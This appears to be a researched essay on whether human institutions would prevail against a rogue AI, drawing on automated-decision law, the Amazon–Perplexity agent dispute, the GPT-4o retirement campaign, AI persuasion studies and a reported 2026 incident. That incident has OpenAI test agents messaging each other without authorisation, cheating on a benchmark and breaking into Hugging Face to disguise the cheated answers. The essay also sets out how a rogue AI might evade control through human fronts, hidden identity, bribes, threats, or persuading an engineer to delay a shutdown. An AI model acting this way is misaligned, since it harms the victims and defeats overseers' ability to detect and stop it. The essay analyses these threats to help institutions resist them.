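Suppose a ministry's AI ranks the bids for a contract and emails the winner. Several things determine whether the state has made a decision.

The first legal question is who has the power to award the contract. If the law gives it to the head of procurement, the AI's ranking of bids is only advice until she acts on it. She may be able to delegate the power, but laws on delegation usually refer to officers or other persons, and software is neither. If she reads the ranking and adopts it, the decision is hers, but a court might still overturn it if she was supposed to use her own judgment and merely approved the ranking.

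The difficult case is an email that goes out without her having considered the matter at all. An Australian court faced a similar case in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and interest on it. In December 2014 an officer of the Australian Taxation Office typed some details into a computer system that generated letters from a template. The resulting letter to Pintarich offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He paid it, but the tax office later asked for the interest as well because the officer had never decided to waive it.

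The Full Court of the Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision usually requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how officials decide, and that complex decisions made without any human mental process were becoming unexceptional. He also worried that people could not safely act on what the state tells them if officials could disown a letter by saying that nobody meant it. Pintarich could not know what the officer was thinking, and all he had was a document from someone with apparent authority to send it. The High Court declined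 to hear a further appeal.

Both views have a drawback in a contest with a rogue AI. Under the majority's rule, an intruder who made the tax office's computers send out a million letters cancelling debts would not have cancelled any debts. But under the same rule, the state or a court could later treat an allied AI's decisions as having no legal effect. Under Kerr's approach, people could rely on the allied AI's letters, but the state might also be bound by some of the intruder's.

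Legislation can avoid the problem by specifying whose decision the output is. Australia had already done this for some departments before *Pintarich*. Its social security law lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. If a provision like that had covered the interest charge, Pintarich would have had a much better case.

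Such a provision establishes whose decision it is, but the decision can still be unlawful. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, Robodebt, that calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission recommended in 2023 that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024.

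Since 2017, Germany has let authorities issue fully automated decisions where a law permits it, but only if the decision involves no discretion. A German tax office can therefore automate a calculation more easily than a judgment about hardship. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

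The Australian provision makes a machine's output binding, while the EU and UK rules identify when the person affected deserves extra protection. None of them makes the AI an official. Even where an AI can make a binding decision on its own, a legislature has to permit it first, and a human office-holder or public body remains responsible.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects this arrangement to come under strain as AI agents increasingly write, interpret and enforce law as well as being subject to it. That shift would challenge theories that legal institutions are legitimate because people made them.

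### Whether people accept a machine's decision as fair

The incumbents' advantage also depends on people complying without force, and they may not if a machine's decision seems unfair. Researchers usually study this by describing the same case to different groups and changing only who decides it.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) in which participants read about legal cases, from a consumer's claim for a refund to a criminal sentence, and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the parties had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision. On average, participants rated the procedure as fairer when the judge was human.

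A hearing and an understandable decision each narrowed the gap. An AI judge that offered both scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. That comparison favors the AI, since a human judge can hold a hearing too. But hearings before an AI would be cheap, so a tax office that cannot afford to have an officer listen to every objection could have an AI listen to all of them.

The reasons for the gap are encouraging for allied AI. Participants preferred human judges mostly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether an AI could understand a litigant's point of view, or would let litigants have their say, mattered less. Beliefs about accuracy can change with evidence, and some evidence now favours AI. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a legal problem that US federal judges had worked on in an earlier experiment.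 The model followed the law every time, compared with about half the time for the judges.

Trust also depends on the type of case. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 people in total. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. They trusted the algorithm especially little in emotionally complex cases. By this measure, procurement was a sensible place for Albania to start, because a dispute over the price of servers is mostly technical.

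Keeping a human involved seems to help more than a hearing does, although the studies are not directly comparable. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) used descriptions of government decisions on policing, school admissions and refugee settlement to compare four arrangements, from full human discretion to full automation. Full automation scored lowest for fairness. A machine's prediction with a high degree of human involvement scored highest, above full human discretion.

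Starke and Lünich (2020) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 572 people about European Union decisions. Participants tended to see an AI that decided alone as illegitimate. When politicians and an AI decided together, participants rated the process and its results the same as when politicians decided alone. They thought, however, that citizens had more access to politicians and more of a say when politicians decided alone.

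More recent work is less favourable to combining human and AI judgment in court. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) found that people saw judges who relied on their own expertise in bail and sentencing as more legitimate than judges who relied on AI. Giving a human the final word may therefore be enough for people to see AI-assisted school admissions as legitimate, but not AI-assisted prison sentences.

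All of these results come from people reading about cases in which they had no stake, and having a stake changes opinions. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told nearly 600 online workers that an algorithm had decided for or against them, and those who got a favorable decision rated the algorithm as fairer. This effect was larger than the effect of learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against particular groups. A losing bidder would probably object to Diella however good its procedures were.

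What people do can also differ from what they say about fairness. The Australian government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people under Robodebt before it abandoned the scheme. Some of this was compelled, since the government could take money from people's tax refunds. But many people paid an unlawful debt that a computer had calculated because the demand came from the government. An AI inside a state can evidently get many people to comply even when its decisions are wrong, at least until a court intervenes.

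Giving a human the power to overrule the machine may also reassure people more than it protects them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. They often defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Green worries that the presence of a human makes a faulty system look acceptable.

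The timing of human involvement also affects the contest with a rogue AI. If an officer must approve each freezing order in advance, the allied AI loses the speed that made it attractive to give the AI its own office. If the AI can freeze an account immediately and the owner can have a human review the order the next morning, the AI keeps most of its speed, and an innocent owner loses access for a night. This arrangement depends on an honest reviewer. In Albania, the people best placed to correct Diella included the heads of the agency now under investigation.

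## Amazon against Perplexity: who decides which AI agents get access?

An AI agent that shops for a private customer needs access to the store, though not a public office like Diella's. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, find a product and buy it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep the assistant out of its store. Customers had given the assistant permission to use their accounts, so the dispute was about whether it also needed Amazon's permission.

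### What the assistant did

Comet runs on the customer's computer. When a customer asks for a pushchair, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains, and this later decided the appeal.

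The dispute began a year before the lawsuit, over an earlier feature that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts managed by Perplexity. Amazon complained in November 2024, and Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon says Perplexity broke that agreement, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon noticed Comet shopping in its store in August 2025 and added a technical block, which Perplexity bypassed within 24 hours.

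Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as Google Chrome, and argued that trespass was still trespass if it involved "code rather than a lockpick". In a blog post quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

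### The customer's permission against Amazon's refusal

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California law. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, favoured Amazon. The court ruled against Power Ventures, which collected people's Facebook data with their consent, because that consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission.

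On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco sided with Amazon, though she thought the question was close. She found that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, barred Comet from customers' accounts and required Perplexity to destroy data it had collected. She suspended the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, according to *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* (Ticong, 2026). The Ninth Circuit then extended the suspension, so the order never took effect.

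At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity" and said that much depended on choosing the right analogy, according to a news report republished by Stockopedia. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The three judges cancelled the injunction on 4 August. They held that the customer accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The assistant could not be the intruder either, since the law applies to persons. The judges distinguished the Power Ventures case on these grounds, as the lawyer Kieran McCarthy explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for using an agent. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the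 court let the decision stand on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Perplexity won on narrow grounds. The judges found that it had probably not entered Amazon's computers, so it did not need Amazon's permission under these two laws. They did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a platform's refusal. They also left other claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore close the account of a customer who used Comet, or perhaps sue her.

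Amazon soon changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon claims that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the judges. The appeal depended on what those servers did, so proof that they had contacted Amazon's servers directly would remove the main reason for the ruling.

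If the ruling means that only a person can "access" a computer under the act, a rogue AI that logged in without anyone directing it might not break this particular law. Prosecutors would then have to look for a person who had launched or helped it. But the judges limited their decision to Comet's dealings with Amazon, and another court might not take their reasoning that far.

### Blocking agents without a court

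Amazon can keep many agents out of its store without winning a lawsuit. Bishop (2026) first reported, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, that on 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI agent Meta had launched days earlier. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had refused. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

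Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta's computers therefore presumably connect directly to Amazon's, as Power Ventures' did to Facebook's. The law might treat two agents differently because of where their software runs, even if they buy the same pushchair for the same customer.

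Whether a shop admits an agent also depends on its commercial interests. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the product bypasses the advertisements. Amazon has security reasons too, since a company that holds thousands of customers' passwords is an attractive target. But its objections would apply to any unapproved agent, including an allied AI. In practice, allied AI gets default access only when the website's owner agrees, so this access is not the general advantage of allied AI that the incumbency argument assumes.

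The dispute also shows why an operator might hide its agent's identity. Amazon wanted Comet's assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could turn it away. An agent that identified itself would have lost access at once, while Comet was still shopping a year later. Amazon also uses robots.txt, a file that lists the automated visitors a site does not want. It added more of OpenAI's agents to the file in November 2025, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that visitors can ignore it.

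Amazon noticed Comet within weeks of its release and Muse within days, even though neither identified itself to Amazon's satisfaction. Both were well-known products whose makers had advertised what they could do. A rogue AI using one customer's login in an ordinary browser would be much harder to spot, although it could do only what that customer's account allowed. If Amazon did spot it, closing the account would take minutes, while going to court would take far longer. Almost 16 months passed between Amazon's first complaint to Perplexity and the injunction, even though Perplexity had a known address and lawyers to represent it.

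### Who answers for what software agrees to

An agent that gains access to a shop can trade there only if its promises bind someone. As the Albanian and Australian cases showed, this is difficult in public law because the power to decide belongs to particular people. It is much easier in private law.

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, and software cannot be one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A firm that uses a program to make contracts is usually bound by them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. A shop whose website accepts an order cannot normally get out of the sale by showing that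 no employee thought about it, whereas the Australian tax office could disown its computer's letter because no officer had decided to waive the interest.

A firm can also be liable when its software gives false information, and *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is an example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt spent about C$1,640 on flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

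Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

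The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also about negligent misrepresentation (careless false statements that someone reasonably relies on), not about whether the chatbot had made a contract.

Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on contracts made by software, for much larger sums, in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading software sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the judges held by four to one that this broke its contract with B2C2. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 should have known about. Since the trades were made by programs, which have no knowledge of their own, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed. He had set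 the extreme price as a fallback for when market data ran out, and was not trying to exploit anyone's error.

That test suits a program that follows fixed rules. It would be harder to apply to an AI agent that worked out its own bargaining strategy, because the agent's developer might have had no view about the price.

These rules help allied AI buy on credit. A supplier can ship servers to a firm whose AI ordered them and send the bill later, knowing it can sue the firm. A rogue AI with no firm behind it would have to pay in advance or use a front, and a contract in the front's name would be as valid as any other. The rules also expose incumbents to liability for their own systems. If a firm's purchasing AI turned rogue and ordered 500 servers, the firm would probably have to pay unless the supplier had reason to be suspicious. An internal spending limit would offer little protection if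 the supplier didn't know about it.

### How a shop can check an agent

A user-agent string can't prove an agent's identity, because the sender can write anything in it. Several companies have therefore designed ways for agents to prove who operates them. In October 2025, Visa published one of these, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites.

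Visa vets the companies that operate the agents and lists a public key for each approved agent in a directory. The operator keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to sign the agent's requests to websites. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

The signature covers the website and page address, the time of the request, its expiry time, a single-use number, and whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop looks up the public key, checks the signature, and rejects the request if it has expired or the number has appeared before. A thief who copied a request could not send it again or use it at another shop. The agent can also attach signed information about the customer and the payment, which lets the shop recognise an existing customer.

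These checks establish which company's agent is at the door. They can't establish whose purposes the agent is serving, and an attacker could exploit this in several ways:

- An attacker who stole an operator's private key could pose as its agent until someone noticed and Visa withdrew the key.
- An attacker who stole a customer's login could give orders to a genuine agent, and the signature would be genuine too.
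- A willing front could open an account in her own name, pay with her own card and pass every check while a rogue AI told her what to buy. Some people already lend their identities to hidden workers in much the same way, as the case of North Korea's remote workers shows.

The scheme would still make things harder for a rogue AI. A human front leaves her real name on record, and investigators can question her. Once Visa removed a stolen key from the directory, every shop that consulted the directory would refuse the key. But Visa would also become a gatekeeper, able to shut out operators it did not approve of.

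Signatures would not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because a shop can verify an agent's signature and still refuse the agent. Amazon could have blocked Comet, Perplexity's browser, more easily if Comet had signed its requests. Operators therefore have a good reason to sign only where shops welcome agents.

The protocol was little used at first. In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases through agents, and predicted that millions of consumers would buy things through agents by the 2026 holiday season. A few hundred purchases among cooperating companies are weak evidence of how well the checks would withstand an attacker.

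People have always browsed the web without signing anything. As long as shops accept such visitors, a rogue AI could use an ordinary browser and pass as a human customer, even if signing were widely adopted. To stop it, shops would have to ask human visitors for proof as well, and some of them would buy elsewhere.

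## The campaign to keep GPT-4o: human loyalty to an AI without authority

In August 2025 thousands of people protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the company brought the model back. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. This was a product dispute between a company and its customers, and no evidence shows that the model organised it. The dispute still tests the incumbency argument's assumption that human cooperation goes to institutions, because people may want to help an AI even when institutions turn it away.

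### Withdrawal and return in August 2025

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Many users liked its warm, agreeable manner, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made it too flattering. On 7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

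Petitions and protests appeared within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", as Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. OpenAI relented and restored the model for paying subscribers in less than 24 hours, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's style.

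Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have shaped these figures.

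People have become attached to other models too. Five days before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, which Anthropic had shut off, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

### Retirement in 2026

Relations between OpenAI and these users worsened over the autumn. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch away from the model a user had picked during a sensitive or emotional conversation. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

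On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called this a "calculated breach of trust" and accused the company of breaking a promise to give plenty of notice. A petition circulating since the first withdrawal reached 21,900 signatures by 17 February, according to GovTech, and more than 22,000 a day later, according to Gizmochina (2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

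OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers and most ChatGPT users don't pay. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% would be several hundred thousand people, far more than signed the petition.

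Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and posting was heavier around the February retirement than in August. The size of the protest therefore does not explain why the first campaign succeeded and the second failed. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI took its subscribers by surprise in August, and that most of them had moved to newer models by February. The need for more time, one reason to restore GPT-4o in August, was also much weaker six months later.

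### Whose side the users took

These users sided with an AI against the company that owned it. GPT-4o held no office and could not pay them, and many of them were paying to use it.

Their reasons were partly personal and partly political. Of the 22,879 posts in which Wu found an explicit reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 29% cited users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. These figures are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o mini, did the main classification. Still, they suggest that OpenAI faced objections to its legitimacy as well as grief. Its legal control over its product was hardly in doubt, but many customers did not accept that it was entitled to use that control in this way. An institution that seems high-handed can lose people's cooperation, and an AI might gain some of it.

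However, these users' help was limited. It consisted mostly of posts and signatures, which took little effort and asked OpenAI to change its mind without challenging its control of the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some tried to build their own versions. But they could only imitate GPT-4o, because OpenAI had never released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Programmers could still pay to use GPT-4o through OpenAI's separate service for developers, but Wu notes that four days after the retirement, the company removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. Customers could not keep that version available because OpenAI owned both the model and the means of running it.

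The campaigners did win a delay of about six months. A rogue AI that doubled its resources every three months, as in the earlier model, could quadruple them in that time. GPT-4o went on answering questions, but an AI with its own aims could use the time to prepare.

A rogue AI might also need far fewer supporters than GPT-4o had. A handful of people could rent the servers and buy the buildings in Karnofsky's scenario. The posts Wu collected came from 6,270 accounts, so if one in every thousand of their owners were willing to do this, the AI would have about six allies. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it could easily be zero, since helping a rogue AI could lead to prison and posting a hashtag carries no such risk. Supporting one side in a war, a choice people in Afghanistan faced, can be far more dangerous than either.

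Most people don't use ChatGPT for companionship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million conversations in which only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. But attachment can also grow out of ordinary work. Lai quotes a post from someone who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business.

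An AI does not need to plan any of this. If a company trains a model to be pleasant to talk to, some users will grow fond of it and resist losing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer might have to withdraw it against the wishes of the users who trusted it most.

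### How well an AI can plead its case

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o without any known request from the model. An AI that wanted help could ask for it, and experiments suggest it would be persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

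The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI systems did.

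Speed seems to account for most of the difference. The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. An AI that invented facts would therefore have more material than an allied AI that kept to the truth.

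In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a related paper by some of the same researchers, found that AI can also get people to sign petitions.

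These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The fundraising conversations showed no remaining effect on donations when participants were offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. An AI would have to keep persuading people to maintain public support, though it would need to succeed only once to get an engineer to postpone a shutdown until morning.

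Admitting to being an AI might not weaken the plea. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant debated an AI, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI saw little point in changing its mind, so they argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. The topics were matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the result might not hold for a request to break a rule.

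### Covert argument

Open pleading has an obvious cost for a rogue AI that is trying to stay hidden. It could instead work its views quietly into everyday conversations, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
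- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such conversations.

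The result suggests that a rogue AI would struggle to win over a broad public without anyone noticing. The covert arguments may have had little effect mainly because the chatbot made few of them, as it had to wait for users to bring up the policy. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might persuade more people, but they would be more likely to notice and report it. A rogue AI could also hide its identity instead of its argument. It could pose as a small business owner and campaign openly for looser checks on server rentals, and most readers would judge only the case it made.

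An AI without authority would still need an audience. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, which is a saving but not a revolutionary one. Incumbents have an advantage in getting attention because governments, broadcasters and chatbot companies already have large audiences, and they could use AI persuaders of their own.

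In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no evidence that AI persuasion was working outside studies. This is mildly reassuring, though a successful covert campaign would be hard to find.

Hidden influence can be much stronger when people ask for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an eBook using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them. The AI's persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people picked a sponsored book. Choosing a book matters less to most people than their politics, and the participants using the assistant had come to it for a recommendation. An official who asks an AI to suggest a supplier is in a similar position.

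### Pressure on a few people

A rogue AI might need only one engineer to leave a server running, or one official to approve a contract, and no public support. A shift of one percentage point is equivalent to about one person in a hundred changing sides, which does little for a party that needs a majority but would mean three people in an agency with 300 staff. The real number might be zero, because betraying an employer is very different from changing one's mind about economic policy, but an average across thousands of people cannot rule out a susceptible few.

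Velez and colleagues' chatbot could only argue. A rogue AI could also offer a bribe, threaten to reveal a secret or promise a job. It could study one official for months and wait until a divorce or debt made them easier to pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment came closer to a real decision, but at most £1 was at stake and agreeing put nobody's career at risk.

Evidence on long relationships is also lacking. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants talked to strangers, and the researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Eight weeks is also short compared with the 15 months GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default. The campaign to keep it shows that some people will defend an AI they have talked to for that long, but not how often this happens, because the people who grew attached were the ones who chose to keep talking.

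Institutions can protect themselves by requiring two people to approve an important decision. If an AI could win over one official in a hundred, and officials responded independently, it would win over both members of a random pair only once in 10,000 attempts. But two officials who consulted the same AI assistant every day would hear the same arguments from a source they both trusted, so the second signature would add much less protection.

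## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: defenders bound by rules

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face used its own AI to find them and work out what they had done. Because Hugging Face owned the servers and had the law on its side, this is the closest real event so far to the contest in the incumbency argument, between AI systems allied with humans and AI systems that are not. However, the agents were only trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power.

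### Two days inside the servers

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began exchanging messages without OpenAI's authorisation. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated at OpenAI's request. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

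Most of the agents already had answers they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look honest. This was wasted effort, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

Investigators traced the first action to Thursday 9 July. On Saturday 11 July the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its public service. They gained administrator powers over several groups of servers in under 13 hours (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. It later counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). These failures did little to protect Hugging Face, because the agents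 could quickly try another approach.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruders had reached its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. According to Willison, OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruders when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials. OpenAI acknowledged this publicly on 21 July.

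### Quick to respond, slow to notice

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security logs, and a pattern among the warnings revealed the break-in. Hugging Face then closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. An owner can do all this without approval from a senior officer or a magistrate, so Hugging Face avoided the delay involved in freezing a bank account. In a fast attack, the right to lock intruders out of one's own computers is probably the most useful legal power an incumbent has, but it applies only to the incumbent's own property.

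Other institutions helped less with stopping the attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but OpenAI identified the culprits by examining its own systems. The two companies cooperated readily after that. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account of the attack. OpenAI could offer a lot because it had records of the agents' messages and reasoning. The victims of a rogue AI running on rented servers might have no such records.

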